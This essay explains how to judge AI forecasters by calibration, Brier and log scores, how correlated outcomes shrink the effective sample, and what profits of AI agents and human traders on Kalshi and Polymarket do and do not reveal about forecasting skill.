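# What realised outcomes show about the calibration of AI forecasters

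## Calibration, scoring rules and how many outcomes a verdict needs

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), statisticians made the grading of such forecasts systematic during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. People now want to grade forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, but often the only record is a purchase or a bet, without a stated probability.

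Suppose two investors decided in 2023 that AI would advance quickly and need far more computing power. Both bought shares in chip makers, and by 2026 both had multiplied their money. One had privately put the chance of a boom at 55%, the other at 95%. We can learn very little about which probability was better from their profits alone, because they held the same shares and made the same gain. If they had written their probabilities down, the boom would be evidence in favour of the bolder one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.55, or about 1.7. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. Someone who began with equal faith in the two investors should end up favouring the bolder one by only 63% to 37%.

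Profit also depends on how people use a forecast, and it can fall even when the forecast improves. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a large online retailer that had used an old, uncalibrated sales model for years. Its buyers had learned to order more than the model suggested. When the firm switched to a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the buyers adjusted.

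### Calibration without knowledge

Checking calibration requires many forecasts, grouped into bins by probability. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this with ten bins. They put every forecast between 0% and 10% in one bin, every forecast between 10% and 20% in the next, and so on, then plot the share of events that happened in each bin against the bin's midpoint. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. FiveThirtyEight, an American site that forecast elections and sport, had 107,962 observations in its 10% bin by June 2019, and the event had happened in 9% of them.

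A calibration plot can look excellent even for a forecaster who knows almost nothing. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a town where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster knows the pattern and alternates between 100% and 0%, while another doesn't and says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on half the days.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, note that a forecaster who always states the true base rate, the overall frequency of the event, has a calibration error of exactly zero. Weather forecasters have a standard version of this, the climatological forecast, which repeats the historical record for the date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such forecasts as "calibrated by construction", though often too vague to be much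 use.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can still be well calibrated, even when base rates change. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks any sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. If the forecaster may randomise, some methods bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as one likes in the long run, whatever the sequence. Without randomisation, Nature can send rain on exactly those days when the forecast probability of rain is below 50%, and the forecasts will stay badly calibrated forever.

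The 2021 paper by Foster and Hart gives a procedure simple enough to run by hand. A forecaster uses only the probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and for each one she tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number there should have been. Suppose it rained on eight of the ten days when she said 60%, a gap of +2, and on thirteen of the twenty days when she said 70%, where fourteen would have been right, a gap of −1. Tomorrow she says 60% with probability one third and 70% with probability two thirds. The weighted gaps cancel (⅓ × 2 against ⅔ × 1), so tomorrow's error tends to offset the old ones whether it rains or not. The gap at 0% cannot be negative and the gap at 100% cannot be positive, so there is always either a forecast with a gap of exactly zero, which she can use on its own, or a neighbouring pair where the gap changes from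 positive to negative, which she can mix in this way.

With steps of ten points, a slight variant of the recipe still keeps her average calibration error to five points in the long run, even though she has not looked at a weather map. Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record.

The recipe requires a great many forecasts, with the outcome of each known before the next is made. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the best proven worst-case guarantee over T forecasts is a total error of the order of T to the power ⅔. For a thousand forecasts, that still leaves an average error of around ten percentage points, ignoring constants. Somebody who made a dozen forecasts in 2022 about the year 2030 had no outcomes with which to correct later forecasts. When outcomes become known only years after the forecast, the base-rate forecaster is a more realistic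 worry for anyone judging AI forecasters. Foster and Hart do not suggest that real forecasters use the recipe on purpose. They argue that good calibration is unsurprising among superforecasters, the people researchers picked out for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, because it is easy to achieve.

Economists have looked for tests of experts that are harder to fake than calibration. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) lists several other statistical tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) compares two experts by their likelihood ratio instead of judging one alone. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract that pays according to the outcome, and examines which forecasters would sign it. It also restates an older impossibility result that, when expertise consists in knowing which model of the world is correct,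 no contract will attract every informed forecaster and deter the uninformed.

Calibration is still useful. If a traveller in an unfamiliar city knows that the local forecasts are calibrated, she can use a "70% chance of rain" to decide right away whether to take an umbrella. Otherwise she first has to learn how often it rains there after a 70% forecast.

### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule grades each stated probability once the answer is known. Two rules cover most of the literature. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is zero at best and otherwise negative. (Conventions vary. Some authors double the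 Brier score and some put a minus sign in front of it, which makes published figures treacherous to compare.)

The table scores four answers to one yes/no question. The "average" columns show the score that a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% should expect from each answer.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Brier, average at 70% | Log, event happens | Log, it does not | Log, average at 70% |
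|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The honest answer, 70%, has the best score in both average columns. A scoring rule is proper if the honest answer always gets the best average score, and strictly proper if no other answer ties with it. Both scores are strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. Her expected Brier score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which Aldous (2019) rearranges into p(1−p) + (q−p)² in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when she states what she believes. Her expected log score is p·log q + (1−p)·log(1−q). Its slope in q is p/q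 − (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero only at q = p, where the score peaks.

Many sensible-looking scoring rules fail. The "linear" score gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to what happened, so 70% on a true event earns 0.7. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but if she says 100%, she expects 0.70. The score therefore rewards exaggeration, and Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper. Counting a forecast as right whenever its favoured side comes true is a milder failure. Honesty doesn't lower the forecaster's expected score, but 51% and 99% earn the same credit, so the count discards nearly all the information in a probability.

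The Brier and log scores diverge near the ends of the probability scale. If a forecaster moves from 90% to 99% on an event that then fails to happen, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log score falls from −2.30 to −4.61. At 100%, the log score is negative infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends this infinite penalty with the example of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and cannot bet again. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, and for a bettor who sizes stakes well, it also tracks the growth of the bettor's money.

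A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the reward is proportional to the score. MacKay, a mathematician at York whose department runs a forecasting tournament for football World Cups, describes how a winner-takes-all prize changes players' forecasts near the end. Those in second or third place stop giving their real probabilities and gamble on winning, since a middling finish earns them nothing. In 2010 MacKay was leading with a few games left, and he switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated so that he could not lose. Attention works much like such a prize, so a commentator who wants to be known as the person who saw AI coming has a reason to say 95% while believing 70%.

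*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every decision problem produces its own proper scoring rule, in which the score is the loss from taking the action the forecast recommends. An investment record can therefore, in principle, be used to score the forecasts behind it. The scoring is coarse when only a few actions are available. If the choice is whether or not to buy, every probability above the buying threshold gets the same score for a given outcome, which is why the investors at 55% and 95% were indistinguishable.

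### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

The Brier score mixes knowledge with calibration, and it is possible to take the mixture apart. Sort the N forecasts into bins by the probability stated. Call the overall frequency of the event f. In bin k there are nₖ forecasts, all stating qₖ, and the event happened at frequency fₖ. Then:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

- Uncertainty is f(1−f). It depends on the questions alone, and it is what a forecaster who always states the base rate would score.
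- Resolution is (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)², the extent to which the bins separate events that happen from events that do not. More is better.
- Reliability is (1/N) Σ nₖ(qₖ − fₖ)², the squared distance between what the forecaster said and what happened. Despite the name, it measures a fault: zero means perfect calibration.

In the town with alternating rain, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The forecaster who knows the pattern has a resolution of 0.25 and a reliability of zero, so her Brier score is zero. The neighbour who always says 50% also has a reliability of zero, but has no resolution and so scores 0.25. A third forecaster knows the pattern but says 75% on odd days and 25% on even ones. He is poorly calibrated, because it always rains when he says 75%. His reliability term is 0.25² = 0.0625, and because he has full resolution, that is also his Brier score. His score is a quarter of the neighbour's,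 so his forecasts are far more useful even though the neighbour is better calibrated.

A forecaster whose "75%" events always happen is easy to correct, because anyone with his record can read "75%" as "100%" from then on. Foster and Hart prove in *Calibeating* that this kind of correction also works in real time. Replacing each forecast with the event's frequency so far on days when the forecaster gave that number lowers the Brier score, over a long run, by the whole reliability term, even if the world keeps changing. No such correction can supply resolution that a forecaster lacks. Foster and Hart advise testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, which seems right for AI forecasters too, provided they leave enough of a record to score.

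Because of the uncertainty term, a score depends partly on which events are forecast. Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.25 where it rains on half the days and a better 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, without showing any more skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A person who answers easy questions about AI can score better than one who answers hard ones, so comparing their averages doesn't show which of them is the better forecaster.

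### How slowly luck averages out

Even on identical questions, the better forecaster often loses. MacKay calculates this for a contest between an ordinary forecaster and a "savant" who knows the true probability of every event. If each event has a true probability of 50%, the savant always says 50% and scores 0.25 whatever happens. The ordinary forecaster is ten points out and says 60%. She scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, so she averages 0.26, which is 0.01 worse than the savant.

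But her score swings by 0.1 either way on each question, ten times the average penalty for her error. The swing in her average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions it is 0.01, equal to the penalty, so she beats the savant if luck favours her by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. After 400 questions she needs two standard deviations of luck, and she still wins about 2% of the time. Aldous did a similar calculation for a contestant who says 40% or 60% at random, and put the chance of winning at around 15% over 100 questions.

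In practice, the comparison is between two fallible forecasters. By MacKay's rule, if their probabilities typically differ by d, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions is at most d/√N. For forecasters who typically differ by ten percentage points over 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, and a gap should exceed 0.02 before it counts as much evidence of a difference in skill. In a forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, MacKay finished first by 0.002, ahead of someone who had been copying the bookmakers. MacKay concludes that his win was probably luck.

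Larger differences in skill do show up in 100-question contests. In Aldous's simulations, a forecaster with typical errors of 10 points wins 92% of the time against one with typical errors of 20 points, and 78% of the time against one with typical errors of 15 points. A hundred resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is known and on which somebody has ruled, are usually enough to tell good forecasters from poor ones, but they don't reliably tell good forecasters from very good ones.

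Aldous simulated a contest among 300 people whose typical errors ran evenly from zero to 30 points, and the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate. The very best never won, because they all gave almost the same answers and so got almost the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the direction that events took. When Aldous made even the best contestants err by five points or more, more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, though by less than one would guess. He also assumes that people's errors are independent of each other, which he admits is unrealistic for contestants who all work from the same evidence. And he cites contrary evidence from real tournaments, in which superforecasters, whom organisers had picked for their earlier scores, stayed accurate over hundreds of questions for two more years. Results from short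 contests deserve more suspicion. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) estimates that with 200 forecasters and ten questions, the top three may owe their places as much to luck as to skill.

Establishing calibration takes at least as many outcomes as establishing a difference in scores. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 forecasts at 70% should expect 14 of the events to happen. The standard deviation of her hit rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about ten points, so anything from 10 to 18 hits is unremarkable. In 22% of such records, her hit rate will be at least 15 points away from 70%, and a calibration chart will make her look overconfident or underconfident. Halving the standard deviation to five points takes 84 forecasts, all at 70%. A forecaster who spreads her probabilities over ten bins needs several hundred resolved questions before the chart is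 informative in every bin.

### When outcomes move together

All of those figures assume that outcomes are independent, which is seldom true in AI. If models become much more capable in one year, benchmark records fall, revenues rise and chip makers sell more, and a forecaster who expected fast progress is right about all of it for a single reason.

The correction is a short formula. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which is about people rating the answers of AI models, states the general fact behind it: for n observations with variance σ² and correlation r between any two of them, the variance of their average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n−1)r). Independent observations would give σ²/n. Setting the two equal yields the effective number of outcomes, the number of independent ones that would carry as much information:

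effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

If 38 outcomes have an average correlation of 0.3, they count as about three independent outcomes, because 38 / (1 + 37 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1. If all 38 were forecast at 70%, the standard deviation of the hit rate would be 26 percentage points, compared with seven if the outcomes were independent. With the correlation, a hit rate of 45% or 95% would be compatible with perfect calibration.

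Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps. Ten outcomes with a correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. Adding 28 more raises that by less than 0.5, and the total can never exceed 1/r, or 3.3. Small correlations matter too: at r = 0.05, 100 questions are equivalent to only 17 independent ones. In MacKay's contest, the forecaster who says 60% on every question wins if more than about 55% of the events happen. With 17 effective outcomes instead of 100, her chance of beating the savant rises from 16% to roughly a third. A forecaster who leans towards fast progress on every AI question is in the same position.

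Varied questions raise the effective number. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to test prompts grouped in families, where only prompts in the same family resemble each other, and the n in the denominator becomes the size of a family. Forty questions in eight unrelated families of five, with r = 0.3 inside each family, have an effective number of about 18. The paper describes the correction as a first approximation when the result is used in a formula for hit rates. For AI forecasts, a bigger problem is that r is mostly a guess, because estimating it properly would take many independent runs of history. It is therefore safer to try several values of r and check whether the verdict changes.

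### Records that somebody picked

Calculating the effective number of outcomes in a record does not correct for selection bias, the error that arises when cases are chosen in a way related to their outcomes. If a magazine profiles ten people because they got rich on an early technology bet, their success rate is 100% however reckless the bet was.

Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises because failures have dropped out of the record, for example when a fund closes, a blog goes offline or a forecaster stops bringing the subject up. It can occur without anyone deliberately picking the successes.

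## AI forecasting agents trading on Kalshi and Polymarket

Researchers have archived every forecast that some AI models made about events on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, the largest prediction market by trading volume. Survivorship bias is much less of a problem with these archives because they include the forecasts that would have lost money. On both markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a forecast of 50%. The archives record each model's stated probability alongside the price at the time, which lets anyone check whether the more accurate models would have made more money.

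### Kelly betting and the log score

Profit measures accuracy exactly if a forecaster uses Kelly betting, which John Kelly worked out at Bell Labs in the 1950s. She sizes her bets to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth. If a contract costs q and she believes the probability is a higher number p, she spends a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of her wealth on it.

Suppose the price is 50 cents, she thinks the event has a 70% chance, and she has $100. Under the formula, she spends $40 on 80 contracts. She ends up with $140 if the event happens and $60 if it doesn't. Her money is therefore multiplied by 1.4 or 0.6, which is her probability for what happened divided by the market's (0.7/0.5 or 0.3/0.5). The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so her log wealth changes by her log score minus the market's. MacKay states the same identity for a gambler and a bookmaker. Over a series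 of bets the ratios multiply, so her money grows by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio between her and the market. If she turned $100 into $1,000 this way, she gave ten times as much probability to the whole run of outcomes as the market did.

An onlooker can't infer her probability from an account like that without knowing how she sized her bets. Kelly betting is risky for anyone who overestimates her edge, and MacKay notes that gamblers commonly stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. If she believes 70% and stakes half the Kelly amount, she ends up with $120 or $80, the same as a full Kelly bettor who believes 60%, so an onlooker can't tell the two apart from the account alone.

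Even profits from full Kelly betting only measure an agent's forecasts against the market's, and they mix calibration with resolution, as any proper score does. An agent can also pick the right side every time and still lose money. If the market price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60% each time, an agent that makes full Kelly bets as if it were 70% will slowly lose wealth over a long series.

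### Profit as a score gap plus a divergence

Most traders don't follow Kelly's formula. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out what profit reveals under a whole family of other strategies. (Kagan works at Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi charges fees on trades, so the company has an interest in the message that good forecasters can profit there. The algebra is easy to check, though.) Their result is:

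expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much better the forecaster scores than the market price. The divergence measures how far her forecast is from the price, and it is never negative. The liquidity loss is the extra she pays because her buying uses up the cheapest offers.

For a yes/no contract, the proof only requires multiplying out a square. Gu and colleagues use twice the Brier score, so the penalty for a forecast of p is 2(x − p)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the market price is q, the matching bet is to buy 4(p − q) yes contracts, or 4(q − p) no contracts if p is below q.

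1. Each contract costs q and pays x, so the profit before liquidity loss is 4(p − q)(x − q).
2. The score gap is the market's penalty minus the forecaster's, 2(x − q)² − 2(x − p)².
3. Write x − p as (x − q) − (p − q) and multiply out. The score gap becomes 4(p − q)(x − q) − 2(p − q)².
4. The first term is the profit from step 1, and 2(p − q)² is the divergence. Profit is therefore the score gap plus the divergence.

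A forecaster might say 90% when the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. She buys 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 contracts for 80 cents. She gains 80 cents if the event happens and loses 80 cents if it doesn't, so on average she makes 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.80 = 16 cents. Her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1.62 = 0.66, while the market's is 0.50 whatever happens. The score gap, the market's expected penalty minus hers, is −0.16. Adding the divergence, 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, gives the 16 cents. She makes money on average even though her forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the market's is off by only 10.

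A forecaster who correctly estimated a 60% probability would buy 0.4 contracts and make 4 cents on average. The overconfident forecaster earns the same 20% return but invests four times as much, and so makes four times the profit.

With a true probability t, the average profit before costs is 4(p − q)(t − q), which is positive whenever the forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the price. In the example, every forecast above 50% makes money on average, but only forecasts between 50% and 70% are closer to the true probability than the price is. When the price equals the true probability, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster earns nothing on average before fees and loses money after them.

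Random error can also leave average profit unchanged. Suppose a third forecaster says 40% half the time and 80% the other half, so that she is right on average. She loses 4 cents per bet when she says 40% and makes 12 cents when she says 80%, for an average profit of 4 cents, the same as the forecaster who always says 60%. Her profit per dollar staked is half as high because she stakes twice as much, but the two forecasters would look equally good if judged only by total profit.

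Accuracy does earn money when the price depends on the bettors' own opinions. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2020) imagine two people who bet with each other at the midpoint between their probabilities, with stakes proportional to the gap between those probabilities. If neither person's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, the one with smaller errors wins on average, by an amount proportional to the difference between their squared errors.

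Profit also equals the score gap on an older kind of prediction market, where a program called an automated market maker sells the contracts and raises the price by a formula as people buy. There, the liquidity loss cancels the divergence exactly. In the example, the forecaster who says 90% would buy her 1.6 contracts at prices climbing steadily from 50 to 90 cents. She would pay $1.12 for contracts worth 96 cents on average and lose 16 cents, which is her score gap. But Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers through order books, and a small order there hardly moves the price. (Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later dropped it.)

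The same forecasts can therefore make a profit or lose nearly all of the forecaster's money, depending on how much she bets. If the forecaster who says 90% makes ten such bets and wins six, the quadratic bets earn her $1.60 in total. With Kelly betting, she would stake 80% of her wealth each time, and $100 would become about $5.

A forecaster can score better than the market on accuracy and still lose money betting against it. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%. Both are badly wrong, but she scores slightly better on the quadratic rule. If she bets by Kelly's formula, she divides her whole bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities and loses 28% of it on average. The quadratic bet on the same forecast makes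 money on average. The Kelly loss is consistent with the identity between Kelly profits and log scores, because she scores worse than the market on the log rule, having given the most likely outcome only 4% when the market gave it 10%.

That case needs at least three outcomes. In a yes/no market, if a forecaster is closer to the truth than the price is, the true probability lies on her side of the price, so any bet in her direction has a positive expected profit before costs. With three or more outcomes, Gu and colleagues prove that the bets matched to a scoring rule make money on average whenever the forecast scores better than the price under that rule and the liquidity loss is no larger than the divergence. No essentially different strategy guarantees this.

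### What the AI agents earned

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which three of the same researchers co-wrote, introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark on which AI models forecast events that are open on prediction markets. Gu and colleagues summarise its leaderboard as showing that several agents beat the market on standard scores but every agent lost money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* instead reports that the leading models were about level with the market on the Brier score, and ahead of it on calibration and returns. The two accounts may be compatible, since a return can be better than the market baseline's and still be a loss, and the 2025 paper also concludes that profiting against prediction markets was still hard for AI models.

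For their new experiment, Gu and colleagues collected 94,453 forecasts from 18 frontier models, counting a few that differ only in their prompt. Each model forecast at least 600 and at most about 3,900 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The researchers simulated trades at the recorded buying and selling prices, assuming that orders did not move the price. They compared the quadratic strategy, which bets in proportion to the disagreement with the market, with five others: equal stakes on every market, a single bet on the largest disagreement in each group, larger stakes on smaller disagreements, and two versions of Kelly betting.

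Five of the 18 scored better than the market, and with quadratic bets all five made profits of 26% to 39% of the money staked. Equal stakes would have earned them 20 to 30 percentage points less. The table splits the returns of five of the 18 into score gap and divergence, as percentages of the money staked.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
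| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (prompt B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |

Even for the best model, more than half of the return came from divergence. GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market and still made 17%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 33%. Four more models also scored worse than the market and made small positive returns, but chance could explain those returns.

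The score advantages behind the profits were small, at most 0.008. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, explains why large ones are unlikely. Against a well-calibrated price, an agent's advantage on the Brier score is its extra resolution minus its own calibration error, and the paper's estimate of this difference is around 0.01 to 0.03. By MacKay's rule, if an agent's forecasts typically differ from the price by ten percentage points, it takes 400 independent questions for an advantage of 0.01 to be two standard deviations above zero.

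Kelly betting wiped out the entire bankroll for many of the models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally good forecasters, beating the market by 0.0039 and 0.0033, but Kelly bets based on Fable's forecasts lost everything, while those based on Sol's multiplied the bankroll more than thirteenfold. The final balances alone are therefore a very misleading way to compare the two models' forecasting skill. These results may be partly due to how the experiment applied the Kelly formula. As printed in the paper, the formula uses the same denominator for "no" stakes as for "yes" stakes, which allows bets larger than the whole bankroll, funded by borrowing. Kelly's own formula for a yes/no bet never stakes more than the bankroll.

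Forecasters with equal scores also had different returns when they placed quadratic bets. Gu and colleagues built four artificial forecasters on 27,516 real markets, each with an average score 0.05 worse than the market's. The four differed in how often their forecasts were far from the market price and in how accurate those forecasts were. One lost 30% of the money staked and another lost 77%.

Calibration predicted returns even less well. In an earlier set of forecasts from Prophet Arena, seven models had an average calibration error of 2.4 percentage points and lost 8.6% on average. Three others had an average error of 8.2 points and lost 7.2%. The standard errors on individual returns are about two to four points, so the two losses are indistinguishable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had calibration errors of just over one point. GPT-5.2 lost 4.4% and Opus made 17.5%, though on different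 sets of markets. Their scores differed more than their calibration, with Opus level with the market and GPT-5.2 trailing it by 0.044.

To test the quadratic strategy with real spreads and fees, Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Only 50.9% of its trades won. Excluding the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

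One successful trade was on whether the American president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. The market price implied a 66% chance. The agent noticed that the order in the news was dated April 18, a day too early to count, so it lowered its forecast to 31% and bought "no" at 37 cents. The president signed none that week, and the agent gained $19.23 on this market, about an eighth of its total gain.

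Gu and colleagues did not intend the pilot to prove that the agent could make reliable profits, and it could not have done so. It lasted less than a month, and its $200 account was too small to move most prices, so the results reflect hardly any liquidity loss. The agent also adjusted its positions every two hours and often sold before the event resolved, so it could profit by predicting the next price without being right about the event.

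The researchers chose the eligible markets by rules set beforehand. They left out questions about what public figures would say, because language models forecast these poorly. They also left out a question on which AI model would be "top" at the end of April, because its rules didn't name a leaderboard.

### What wallets show about human traders

Human traders rarely write down their probabilities, so researchers work from trades and outcomes. Joshua Della Vedova's 2026 study of 222 million trades, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. About 70% of the bots' advantage came from buying earlier. On average, they bought more than eight days before a contract resolved, compared with about three days for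 casual traders, who often bought after the price had moved.

Della Vedova concludes that forecasting and execution (getting a good price) are nearly independent skills. But "accuracy" in this study is a hit rate, not a proper score. Someone who buys contracts at 85 cents and wins 80% of the time has an impressive hit rate but loses an average of 5 cents per contract. She paid more than the true probability justified, so her forecasting was at fault as well as her execution. The study does show that a trader's hit rate reveals little about her profits. The pattern didn't hold for 14.1 million stock-option contracts, where traders also choose a strike price and an expiry date; the more accurate traders there earned more.

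Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of users in profit took 76.5% of the gains. The winners tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them. Their results persisted modestly from month to month, but Akey and colleagues say this may reflect sample selection rather than skill.

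Studying the methods of traders picked for their past profits doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) examines 15,412 wallets, the top 1% of about 1.5 million by estimated profit, and warns that choosing them in hindsight does not establish that their owners had any expertise beforehand. A wallet's results may also not be those of a single trader. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

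A better test is whether more accounts do well than luck would produce, and whether the same accounts do well again. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies this test to groups of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different dates, and splits each account's profit between betting on whether the event would happen and betting on when. Among 13,241 accounts with timing profits or losses in at least five groups, 7.8% had a statistically significant timing profit, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone. The paper estimates that between 1.4% and 3.8% were skilled at timing, and almost none at judging whether events would happen. Of the accounts with significant timing profits in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% were significant again in the later half, compared with 9% of the others. So a very small share of accounts show real skill, and detecting it took thousands of accounts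 with repeated bets.

Accounts can also pass such tests of skill without forecasting well. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a classifier that labels 54,477 Polymarket accounts as skilled by comparing each account's profits with what it would have earned by choosing at random whether to buy or sell. These accounts include people who read basketball injury news faster than everyone else, arbitrageurs who exploit inconsistent prices, and possibly a few traders with inside information.

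When everyone bets on the same event, even thousands of profitable accounts may not be evidence of skill. In the 2024 American presidential election, traders in Republican areas made more money than traders elsewhere. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines whether they were better forecasters or had simply bought more Trump contracts in a year when Trump won. If they were better forecasters, an area's long-standing politics, measured by its 2020 vote, should have predicted profit on its own, but it didn't. Profits were higher where the vote had shifted towards Trump since 2020, which is where the buyers of Trump contracts lived. Those contracts all depended on the same election result, so the effective number of outcomes was close to one, however many people held them.

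### Taleb's objection

Contrary to the view taken so far, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, thinks a gap between profit and calibration shows a flaw in calibration as a measure, not in profit. He argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020) that calibration "mistracks real life outcomes outside narrow binary bets", and that a good record on yes/no questions can even lead to the wrong conclusion about those outcomes.

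He tells the story of a trader who tells his manager that the market will go up, and the manager is furious to discover that the trader has bet on a fall. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the trader is right to expect a rise, but he is also right to bet against it because the average change is a loss of 2.3%. Scoring his forecasts would not measure his judgment of how far the market could fall, which his expected profit depends on.

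The problem gets worse when outcomes have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. Taleb compares the average outcome above a high threshold with the threshold itself. For a bell curve, the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so knowing the chance of crossing it is nearly enough to work out the expected payoff from large outcomes. For a power law with exponent α, the ratio approaches α/(α − 1), which is about 7.7 when α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration. If a product's sales followed such a curve, the cases that passed a million would average about 7.7 million. An investor who knew only the exact probability of passing a million would still lack most of the information they need. Taleb notes that in some fields, such as venture capital, a very low probability of success can be good enough.

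Poorly calibrated forecasts can also make money on prediction markets when a contract is cheap. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally disagreed with the market by 70 to 90 percentage points. They were wrong in about nine out of ten of those cases, but the bets still returned nearly 200%. In one case, Gemini gave a 22% chance to more than two inches of rain in Dallas in January, when the market price implied 98%. "No" cost 5 cents and paid $1. These bets were a tiny share of the total, so the 200% figure is unreliable, but they were profitable in the range where the models were worst calibrated.

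Profit is a poor guide to whether to believe a forecaster's 70%. Taleb is right that calibration is a poor way to choose a fund manager, but that is a different decision. His trader could be perfectly calibrated about the market's direction and also rich. The two chip investors made the same profit with probabilities of 55% and 95%, and a skewed payoff allows an even wider gap. Someone who gave an AI boom only a 10% chance would still have good reason to buy shares that would rise twentyfold if it happened.

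Forecasters can meet part of the objection by giving probabilities for several thresholds, such as sales of one million, ten million and a hundred million. Taleb would reply that reproducing an open-ended payoff takes an infinite series of such bets. Forecasts for a few thresholds would still give much more information about the tail than a single yes/no question. Aldous and Bruss acknowledge that their result that accuracy is beneficial excludes unlikely events with large consequences, for which they say squared error is the wrong measure.

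Fat-tailed returns also make profit a worse guide to skill. If one investment in a hundred supplies most of a fund's return, how skilled the fund looks depends largely on whether it happened to hold that investment. Another fund with equally good judgment could easily have missed it.

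## The Situational Awareness hedge fund, 2024 to 2026

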